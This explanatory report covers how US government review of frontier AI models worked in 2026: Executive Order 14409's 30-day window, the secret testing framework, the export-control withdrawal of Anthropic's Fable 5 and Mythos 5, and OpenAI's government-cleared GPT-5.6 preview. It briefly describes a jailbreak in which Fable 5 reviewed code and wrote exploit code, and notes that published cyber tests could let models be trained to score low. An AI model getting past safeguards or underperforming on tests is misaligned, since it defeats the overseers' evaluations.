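# How government approval requirements shape the training and release of frontier AI models

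## What is an approval requirement, and at which points can it hold up a model?

An approval requirement is a rule or practice under which a company may not take its next step with a product until a government agrees. Makers of drugs, aircraft and nuclear reactors have long worked under such requirements, and in 2026 developers of frontier AI models had to start planning for something similar. Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time, such as the GPT models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude models. A model that can find and repair flaws in a hospital's software can also help an intruder exploit them. Officials who worry about such uses want to examine a model before its public release, and some proposals would have them step in before the developer has trained it.

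The usual legal term for an approval requirement is approval regulation. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, describe it as a licensing and certification framework that clears a product for development, production and marketing. The company must demonstrate safety through testing and analysis before the regulator gives permission. For AI, Mark and Scher consider requiring approval at three points: training a model, releasing its weights, and providing access through an API. The weights are the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run it. An API lets customers use a model that stays on the developer's servers.

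Much of what governments ask of AI developers is not an approval requirement in this sense. A company may have to publish a document or let officials run tests and still be free to launch on the date it chose.

### Where the licensing proposal came from

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed to a US Senate committee on 16 May 2023 that a US or global agency license the most powerful AI systems (PBS, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2023).

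Two months later, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, who included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as academics and think-tank researchers, developed the proposal in more detail in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They wanted governments to support the creation of safety standards, see what developers were building, and secure compliance through measures ranging from voluntary certification to licences. A licence could cover deployment alone, as with drugs, or development as well. They gave several reasons for covering development: a model can be stolen before its release, developers use models internally and try them on small groups before launch, and some models may never go on sale.

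They thought only the highest-risk activities warranted a licence, and only where other approaches looked inadequate. For the models of 2023, they thought the burden might have been out of proportion to the danger. They also warned that early rules could reflect a poor understanding of the technology and then be difficult to change, that agencies without expertise could fall under the influence of the companies they oversee, and that regulation can strengthen incumbents.

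Altman's position on government approval shifted. In May 2025 he told senators that prior government approval of models would be "disastrous", according to Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025). Fortune (2025) contrasted this testimony with his earlier call for a federal agency to license and audit models. By September 2026 the US government was reviewing OpenAI's Astra model before its release, and Altman was calling that voluntary review a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

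### From plan to release

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic finished in early 2026, is a useful example because its system card gives dates for some of the steps. A system card is a type of model report, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards.

Work on a frontier model starts well before its final training run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports that companies first run experiments at various scales, generate synthetic data, test which ideas work, and train models that they never release. This planning stage has no fixed length and uses more computing power than the final run.

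The training run comes next and has two parts. In the first, pre-training, the model learns from a very large body of data, usually by predicting the next piece of text. Anderljung and colleagues write that training a frontier model takes up to several months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, finds that training time for frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It estimates a ceiling of about nine months, because algorithms and chips keep improving during a run and a developer planning a longer one would do better to start later with better tools. On current trends, frontier runs will reach that ceiling around 2027, though Epoch's 90% interval extends from 2025 to 2029.

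Post-training comes next and shapes the model's behaviour and skills. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic aimed for an assistant that acts in line with the values in a document the company calls Claude's constitution.

Testing overlaps with these stages. Anthropic evaluates several "snapshots", or copies of a model saved at various points in training. These include a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which better shows what the model could do for a determined misuser. Anthropic also gave Mythos Preview to outside testers, including government organisations, whose tests covered cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

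The next step was internal deployment, the use of a model by its developer's own staff and systems. Early signs of the model's strength worried Anthropic enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour review before widespread internal use, to check that the model would not damage the company's infrastructure. Staff got an early version on 24 February 2026 and worked with some version of the model for six weeks before Anthropic published the system card, its full account of the risks. *Overview*, an unofficial online guide to the card, dates it to 7 April.

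Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic gave it only a limited preview, a release to a small set of named customers, in this case a few partners using it for defensive security work. Anthropic said its safety framework, the written policy that links dangerous capabilities to safeguards, had not required this restriction.

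OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had a preview before its general release. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the preview began on 26 June 2026, and the press reported twelve days later, on 8 July, that the administration was clearing a broad launch. Epoch AI notes in its work on the lifespan of AI chips that developers often announce models weeks or months after training ends. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates*, counted only six weeks between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and a 30-day review would take up most of that time.

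### Where a government can step in

**Before training**, a regulator can judge only the developer and its plan, because there is no model to test yet. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that a development licence could require protection against theft, a register of safety incidents, and a risk assessment before each new training run. They point to precedents in other fields. In the United States, an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before anyone may test it, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government and accept inspections. A regulator could also require the developer to assess a saved copy of the model partway through a run, before training continues.

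**Before internal use.** A model used inside the company often has fewer safeguards and more powers than the version customers see, and it may be able to change the company's code or launch training runs. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how the European Union's AI Act, state laws in California and New York, and a proposed US federal law treat internal use. It finds that these rules rely mostly on reports and summaries, and that the federal proposal allows no enforcement until a system leaves the company. The paper contrasts this with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site with live access to monitoring data. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) also finds outside oversight limited, and recommends fuller disclosure of what internal models can do, how staff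 use them and what safeguards apply.

An approval requirement at this stage would also be hard to apply, because internal systems have no launch date and few fixed versions. Developers keep adjusting them and connecting them to other systems, so a system could soon differ from the version that was approved.

An approval requirement can hold up a model **before release**, when the model is finished or nearly so and the public does not yet have it. This is the natural point for a test. However, "release" can mean either the date a model goes to trusted partners or the date it goes to the public. The 30-day window in Executive Order 14409, President Trump's June 2026 order on advanced AI, comes before a model goes to trusted partners. The law firm Fenwick notes in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that general release typically follows the partner phase, so the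 delay to the open market can exceed 30 days.

A government can also force a developer to withdraw a model after release. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. According to the Center for American Progress, in practice it removed the models from public access altogether.

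Such a recall depends on the developer's control of the servers, so it no longer works once the weights are in circulation. In February 2023, Meta gave researchers who applied access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week, according to Anderljung and colleagues, users had posted them on several websites. A government can reliably hold back a model with public weights only before its release.

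### Duties from disclosure to licence

Governments can attach duties of very different strength to these points. In practice, a developer with a launch date can judge a duty's strength by what happens if the agency never answers.

| Duty | Example | Does silence let the developer proceed? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a document | A system card | Yes. No agency has to respond. |
| Notify an agency | California's confidential summaries of risk from internal use | Yes. The duty ends when the report arrives. |
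| Give testers access | Voluntary tests by the US Commerce Department | Yes, unless a separate rule ties release to the result. |
| Wait a fixed period | A review window of 30 days | Yes, once the period ends. |
| Obtain consent | Approval of a new drug | No. Silence means further waiting. |
| Hold a licence | A banking licence | No for a new applicant. A holder may carry on within the licence's terms. |

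The important distinction is between a fixed wait and a consent rule. With a fixed wait, the developer knows in advance the longest it could have to wait, and an agency too slow or understaffed to respond in time loses its chance to object. If the developer needs consent, the same slowness holds up the model. A fixed wait can work much like a consent rule if officials may restart the clock whenever they ask a new question, because even a 30-day wait then has no certain end.

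Giving testers access to models is the duty with the longest record in the United States. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026) runs voluntary evaluations of models before release, and Anthropic and OpenAI have taken part since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank.

Licensing is the strongest requirement because the government can revoke a licence, but it need not be the slowest. Anderljung and colleagues note that a government could license either the activity or the company. If each deployment needs its own licence, the developer faces a new decision for every model. A licensed company could release several models without asking again, much as a bank does not seek permission for each loan, but losing the licence would put its whole business at risk.

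### How a voluntary test can work as an approval

On paper, the US system of 2026 belongs in the middle of that table. The Federal Register text of Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access for up to 30 days. It contains no consent step, and a clause bars reading the section as authority for any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

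The export controls on Anthropic came ten days after Trump signed it. Two weeks later, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in a limited preview, which it said the government had requested. Altman called this "bad news" in a public post, because the company had planned an open launch. The Center for American Progress reads the action against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every later model. A developer that declines a voluntary review saves a few weeks, but it may lose far more if officials can use another law to take its product off the market, even if the testing scheme itself gives them no power to do so. Fenwick also points to commercial pressure, since the federal government is a significant customer for many of these developers.

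Secrecy has the same effect. The White House finalised the framework in August 2026 without publishing it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covers and who has access to it. A company without access cannot check its model against written criteria, so the surest sign that it may go ahead is an official's word.

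OpenAI's motives are uncertain. The Center for American Progress, an advocacy group hostile to the administration, inferred that OpenAI took note of Anthropic's treatment. That is plausible, but Conner wrote both the group's article and the later one, so the two are not independent. Altman described the talks differently, as a "collaborative back and forth" in which OpenAI made "many changes", according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI may have wanted the government's findings, or shared its concerns.

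The effect on the launch is easier to establish. OpenAI gave up its planned release because the government asked, and released GPT-5.6 widely only after talks with senior officials. This is de facto approval, since the company acted as if it needed the government's consent even though no law required it.

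## What does the US government ask for before a release?

The US reviews of 2026 are based on Executive Order 14409, which fills three pages of the Federal Register, and a seven-page framework that officials wrote to carry it out. The White House has not made the framework public. Several developers also have testing agreements with the Commerce Department that predate the order. All of these arrangements are formally voluntary, and they involve different agencies at different points before a launch.

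### The testing agreements

CAISI's voluntary testing began with Anthropic and OpenAI and had spread to most of the leading US developers by the time Trump signed the order. On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their frontier models before deployment, according to AI Law Wiki (2026), an online reference site.

Some commentators thought this was enough. That same week, the James Madison Institute took up a proposal by two policy writers, Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier. Under the proposal, developers would agree to show CAISI any model with materially new capabilities a few weeks before its public release, and the government would use that time to identify threats and coordinate a response. The institute pointed out that this would require no new legislation or legal authority. The White House instead designed a second process and put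 other agencies in charge of it.

### What the order provides

Most of Executive Order 14409 is about defending computer systems. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and an emerging route of attack. Section 2 of the Federal Register text directs agencies to strengthen government networks and sets up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate their repair. It also directs the Department of Homeland Security to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks, local utilities and other defenders obtain cybersecurity tools, including the most capable AI models where appropriate.

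That aim explains the order of access in section 3, which covers new models. The government gets access to a powerful model first, then selected partners do, so that they can fix their systems before attackers have the same tool.

Section 3 gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the process. It put the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) in charge. The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, was only one of the bodies they had to consult.

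Clause 3(a) calls for a classified process for testing how well a model can carry out advanced cyber operations. Officials must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The threshold depends only on cyber capabilities, so a model that gave expert help with a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered. It does not depend on the amount of computing power used in training, so a developer cannot tell from its hardware plans whether the order will cover its next model.

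The director of the NSA makes the determination, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the director of CISA and others in the Department of War. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the NSA director determines only the threshold or also whether each model has crossed it. In practice the difference may be small, since whoever sets a secret threshold on a secret test has largely decided which models exceed it. The clause does not name the Commerce Department among those the director must consult, although the department's centre had been testing frontier models for two years.

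Developers have no right to see their results. Officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

Clause 3(b) describes the voluntary framework, and the order sets no penalty for declining to take part. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. It can then give officials access to a covered model for up to 30 days, on terms that protect the developer's secrets and guard against theft by insiders. It can also work with the government to choose the trusted partners that will get the model early.

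Clause 3(c) disclaims any licensing or preclearance requirement, but it limits only how officials may read section 3. Section 5 preserves every power that other laws give federal departments. The Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, against Anthropic ten days after the order was signed. Section 5 also states that the order creates no right enforceable in court against the government, so a developer whose review took 45 days could not sue over the 30-day limit unless another law gave it grounds.

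### When the 30 days start

Under clause 3(b), the government's access can last at most 30 days and comes before the date when developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The window therefore ends when the first outside partners receive the model, normally before the public launch. The word "other" suggests that the drafters thought of the government as the first trusted partner.

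The 30 days come before release to partners, but many summaries tie them to the wrong event. The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized AI executive order* puts them before "planned release", without mentioning that this means release to partners. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, a Fortune article (Forlini, 2026), puts them before public release. The law firm briefings from Fenwick and A&O Shearman (*Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*) have the timing right.

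Counting back from the public launch instead of the partner release can put a schedule off by weeks. Suppose a developer plans to give partners a covered model on 1 October and launch it publicly on 29 October. Under the order, government access could begin as early as 1 September, which is 30 days before the partner release and 58 days before the public launch. A planner who counted back 30 days from the public launch would expect government access to begin on 29 September, two days before the partner release.

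| Stage | What happens | Time limit in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Designation | The developer asks whether its model is a covered frontier model | None |
| Government access | Officials examine the model | Up to 30 days, ending at the planned release to partners |
| Partner access | Trusted partners use the model | None |
| Public release | The developer opens the model to everyone | None, and no consent step |

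The order sets a maximum length for government access but no minimum, so a developer could offer a week and still be within its terms. The period is counted back from a date the developer chooses, rather than starting with an event such as the delivery of a complete set of documents, and the order gives officials no express power to extend it. The order also does not cover cases where officials have not finished their review by the planned date, or where a developer wants to release directly to the public without a partner phase. The unpublished framework may cover these cases.

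The first stage could matter as much as the second, because the government has no deadline for telling a developer whether its model is covered. A developer can ask while the model is still in training and continue other work while it waits, but post-training may change the model's cyber skills, which could make an early answer outdated.

### From 90 days to 30

Trump had been due to sign an earlier version of the order but dropped it on 21 May. That draft would have given the government 90 days with a model. Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026) traces the text from the draft to the revised version of 2 June.

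*Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a commentary on the online forum LessWrong, found the signed order almost identical to the leaked draft, except that the review was cut to 30 days. According to the commentary, Trump had rejected the draft as too regulatory, and his remarks had led its author to expect a much larger concession. A&O Shearman also regards the shorter window as the most significant change, and describes it as a compromise.

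The change made a large difference to developers' release schedules. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 six weeks apart. If each had needed a 90-day review, the second would have been ready before officials were halfway through the first. With a 30-day review, a developer releasing models at the same pace would have less than two weeks for the partner phase, unless it let one model's review overlap with the next.

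The procedures around the window remained, including the classified benchmark. The LessWrong commentary objected most strongly to these procedures, arguing that the order laid the groundwork for a licensing regime and that developers' employees had a right to know how the system worked. Most of those employees have no security clearance, so an engineer could be responsible for keeping a model's hacking skills below a level that the government isn't allowed to disclose to them.

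### The unpublished framework

The order left most practical questions to the framework. The Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office for cyber policy, reportedly sent a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which jointly submitted edits, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *White House moves toward voluntary AI model review framework* (2026). On 3 August, a White House official announced that the framework was complete by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. The official would not describe its contents or say when companies would start using it.

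White House staff went over the framework with companies the next day. Forlini reported that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic attended, along with some smaller companies. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that even the companies that had commented on the draft had not seen the details before that day. The two accounts can both be true if the three developers had edited an earlier version and had not yet seen the final one.

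Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that the White House would give details of its AI framework only to participating companies (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Other companies therefore have to decide whether to join before they can read the terms. Semafor reported that the framework would probably mirror the evaluations already under way, which gives outsiders some idea of what to expect. Google, for example, said on 21 July that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model, before the framework was final.

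The most specific leak concerns open models, whose weights anyone can download. Three unnamed people familiar with the policy told POLITICO that it would not apply to open-source or open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). The order does not require this exemption, since it defines a covered model by its capabilities. One possible reason is that open models were less capable than the best American closed ones.

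If the report is accurate, the framework exempts open-weight models, which a government cannot recall after release. The exemption adds little risk while open models lag well behind in cyber skills, but it becomes harder to defend as they catch up. It could also influence whether a developer releases weights or sells access, because only selling access would lead to a review.

#### What the freedom-of-information case has revealed

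Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records with certain exemptions. On 1 September it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, and the Commerce and Treasury departments. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's case that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release products and which customers get them, without oversight from Congress. The claim that officials choose which products reach the market goes further than the text of the order.

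*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the government's first response was 132 pages, almost all of them blacked out. The pages showed little more than that Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, were involved. The two sides then reached an agreement in September. In early November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration had still declined to produce the key documents.

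The refusal came in a letter of 30 October, with an index describing each record that the government was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), an article on a small news site, summarises both. The index lists 30 records totalling 60 pages:

- The framework itself, seven pages dated 31 July 2026 and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".
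- A draft executive order on AI security dated 24 May, three days after Trump dropped the earlier version. It includes discussion of legal authority between the cyber director's office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel.
- Twenty-eight messages to AI developers, dated 25 June to 17 September, that identify trusted partners cleared to receive a covered model before its release.

The messages are the best documentary evidence of how the system works. The order describes choosing partners as a collaboration, but the index describes developers submitting confidential customer lists to the cyber director's office and officials replying with the names they have cleared. This resembles government consent, at least for the partner phase. The procedure was under way more than a month before the date on the framework. The first message came one day before OpenAI opened its limited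 preview of GPT-5.6, though the published description of the index does not link any message to a particular model. The description also does not show whether officials rejected any customers, or what they would have done if a developer had gone ahead without an answer.

The letter also made the framework appear to be classified. The order makes the benchmark classified but has no such provision for the framework. In August the White House official had told Axios that the government was not obliged to broadcast material just because it was unclassified, which implied that the framework was unclassified. In October the government withheld it partly under the exemption for classified national security information, and warned of "grave damage to national security" from disclosure. Officials may have classified the text in the meantime, or the White House official may have spoken imprecisely.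 As of 6 November, the framework was still unpublished, and Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's grounds for withholding it.

#### What a developer still cannot learn

A developer outside the process does not know what score makes a model covered, or what happens when testers find a problem. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, lists other unknowns: the companies covered, the evaluation criteria, the trusted partners' identities, and the reasoning behind any result. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller AI companies have complained about the secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision to keep the document private "baffling".

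The government has a better reason to keep its test secret than to keep its procedure secret. If it published its cyber tasks, developers could train models to do badly on them, and attackers would learn which techniques worry officials. But it could keep the benchmark classified and still publish the deadline for an answer, the route for an appeal and the consequences of saying no, since these reveal nothing about hacking. The order's wording would allow roughly this.

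Participants know more, but how much more is uncertain. The framework is only seven pages long, so it probably leaves much to discussion between officials and each company.

### American testers before British ones

Developers must also decide when to involve other governments. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests frontier models before release, and in September 2026 the US government asked for its own testers to see new models first.

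The order does not mention Britain, and its effect there depends on whether the British institute counts as a trusted partner. If it does, the order gives the US government up to 30 days with a covered model before the institute can start. If it does not, the developer can send the model to both governments on the same day. Axios reported in August that it was unclear whether any foreign government would qualify. In October Conner was still asking whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments at all.

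A fixed order of testing would lengthen the schedule, because the two governments' testing periods would no longer overlap. If each took 30 days, a developer would wait 60 days instead of 30, or would have to cut the British tests short to keep its launch date. Shortening those tests would lose useful information, because the British body has far more money. CAISSI, as the American centre is now called, receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

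### Who a developer now answers to

CAISSI stands for the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its position had been weakening before it took the new name in the autumn. The White House hired a director in April and dismissed him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has been acting director since. In June, administration officials told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cited The Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

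Two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story ABC News carried on 8 November, that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously, and neither the office nor the exact terms are public. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress its findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

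A developer can show its weak points to a technical body more freely if that body has no say over the launch. Once the same findings go to the White House, which clears the developer's early customers, a candid disclosure could count against the developer.

On 29 September the White House issued a second AI order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), alongside a voluntary industry accord. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them at the event. Days later Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

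The office that had handled the framework then lost its director, at a time when CISA, one of the agencies the order put in charge of the framework, also had no permanent leader. *Pentagon CIO replaces White House cyber director Sean Cairncross in major shakeup* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 20 November that Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, would replace Cairncross as National Cyber Director. *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Clayton is to run the office until the Senate confirms Davies. The country's intelligence chief therefore also leads the president's AI task force and, for now, the office that clears developers' early customers.

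## What happened when the US government held models back in 2026?

Officials first held back a frontier model before the framework existed. In June 2026, the government restricted new models from two companies within two weeks, using a legal order against Anthropic and a request to OpenAI. On 26 June, both companies announced releases limited to customers that officials had approved.

| Date (2026) | Anthropic | OpenAI |
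|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | |
| 12 June | Receives the order and withdraws both models | |
| 24 June | | Tells staff that GPT-5.6 will have a limited release |
| 26 June | May offer Mythos 5 to listed US organisations | Opens GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies |
| 30 June | Government lifts the controls | |
| 1 July | Restores access | |
| 7 July | | Announces a launch date after a reported go-ahead |
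| 9 July | | Releases GPT-5.6 broadly |

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, as Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations doing defensive security work.

In the weeks before Fable 5 launched, US officials, Britain's AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours trying to break its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). None of them found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards across a wide range of dangerous tasks.

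The dispute started when Amazon researchers prompted Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other senior officials. International Business Times UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* repeats this account from other outlets and adds that it was unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to run the tests. Officials then called Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and later complained that he had not taken the problem seriously. The commentator thezvi writes in *AI #173* that Amodei tried to explain why he saw no need to shut the model down.

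Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter barred the company from giving either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg, which saw a copy and whose story News Times republished as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the letter an "is-informed letter", which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The law firm called the extension of export controls to AI models unprecedented.

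The order barred only foreigners from using the models, but it covered those inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic employees, and it took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that night, three days after launch.

#### The government's concern

Lutnick's letter did not explain the danger, so Anthropic had to work it out from conversations. In its statement that evening, the company said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which consisted of asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix any flaws. Anthropic had seen a demonstration that revealed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known.

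In a fuller account on 30 June, Anthropic added that Fable 5 had, in one case, written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic then gave the same task to other models, and reported that every one it tried could do it, including its own less capable Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did not stop attackers from getting this help, because other models could provide it. Anthropic had the strongest interest in getting the order lifted, but its claim is specific enough for others to check.

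US officials may have been worried about more than jailbreaks. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that companies besides Amazon had given warnings, and that officials were concerned about Mythos reaching partners too closely linked to China, reportedly a South Korean telecoms provider. Lutnick's later letters refer to "diversion risks", an export-control term for goods ending up with the wrong users, which fits a concern about partners at least as well as one about jailbreaks. A better safeguard on Fable 5 would not have kept Mythos from an unsuitable customer.

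The Commerce Department also imposed the controls without an interagency review. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its export-control bureau, confirmed this to a House committee and said no review was required, S&P Global (2026) reported on 17 July. So Anthropic's weeks of pre-launch testing with one part of the government did not protect it from action by another part.

#### What changed before access returned

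Anthropic's staff flew to Washington and met officials on Monday 15 June, according to thezvi. The next day, Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) reported that the two sides had found no solution. The talks continued daily.

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions on an approved list, and to its own foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The more dangerous version came back first because officials could name its users. Fable 5 stayed restricted until Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown.

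By then Anthropic had added a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches conversations and blocks dangerous requests, and had trained it to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, but also stops more harmless requests during ordinary coding. It also says CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the government's own testers rated the old safeguards that highly, the classifier probably did not turn an unsafe model into a safe one.

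Anthropic had also promised to give the government earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, assign technical staff to help the evaluators, report serious jailbreaks quickly and provide computing power for government research. According to Cyber Security News (2026), Lutnick cited commitments of this kind, including working with the government on release protocols for future models, as the basis for lifting the controls in his letter of 30 June. The department kept the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic failed to meet its obligations or circumstances changed.

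These promises probably mattered more than the classifier, since they are what the government cited. They also continue to apply after the episode. Anthropic now plans each major release knowing that the department has tied the company's freedom from licensing to its cooperation.

In its 12 June statement, Anthropic supported giving the government the power to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in law, but complained that this action did not meet that standard. It also warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly all new releases, because every developer's safeguards have such gaps. Anthropic has since begun drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposal scores a jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone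 could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account of the evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on at least added capability.

### GPT-5.6

To avoid a surprise, OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month, including in meetings between Altman and the White House in early June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The company knew it might have to stagger the release, but it did not expect to need officials' approval for each customer.

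On Wednesday 24 June, Altman told staff that, at the government's request, the model would go first to a small group of partners, two people told The Information. He spoke to Lutnick the same day. A source familiar with the conversation told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model, a much wider check than his department had made before acting against Anthropic.

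The request came from the National Cyber Director's office and the White House science office, according to an unnamed source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The source said they made it because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. Axios described the request as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

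OpenAI's own assessment was less alarming. *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* placed Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, below the "Critical" level for cyber capability in OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. In tests on the Firefox and Chromium browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete working one by itself. The post still gave uncertainty about the model's abilities as one reason for a phased release, so OpenAI had its own safety reason for going slowly, although it had planned an open launch.

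The preview opened on 26 June to about 20 companies. Accounts differ on how much control officials had over the list. In its post, OpenAI said only that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government". Altman told staff in a memo that the government was approving access one customer at a time, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI told Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, that it shared names and the government gave feedback. The records index described in the previous section supports Altman's account, since it lists messages from 25 June onwards in which officials named cleared partners.

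During the preview, CAISI ran more tests and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On Tuesday 7 July, a source confirmed to Axios that the administration had given the go-ahead (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026), and late that night OpenAI announced a public launch for Thursday. The broad release came on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began and about six weeks after the first government previews in late May.

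It's hard to tell how much the review improved the model. Altman called the government's technical capabilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), but the article does not list the changes that OpenAI made. On the first day of the preview, OpenAI had announced that human testers would spend two more weeks attacking the model's safeguards before launch. The preview lasted almost exactly that long, so the company may have used much of the wait for this testing.

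### Who chose the early customers

Until June, developers decided for themselves which organisations got a restricted model. Anthropic picked the members of Glasswing, and OpenAI ran a similar programme called Daybreak.

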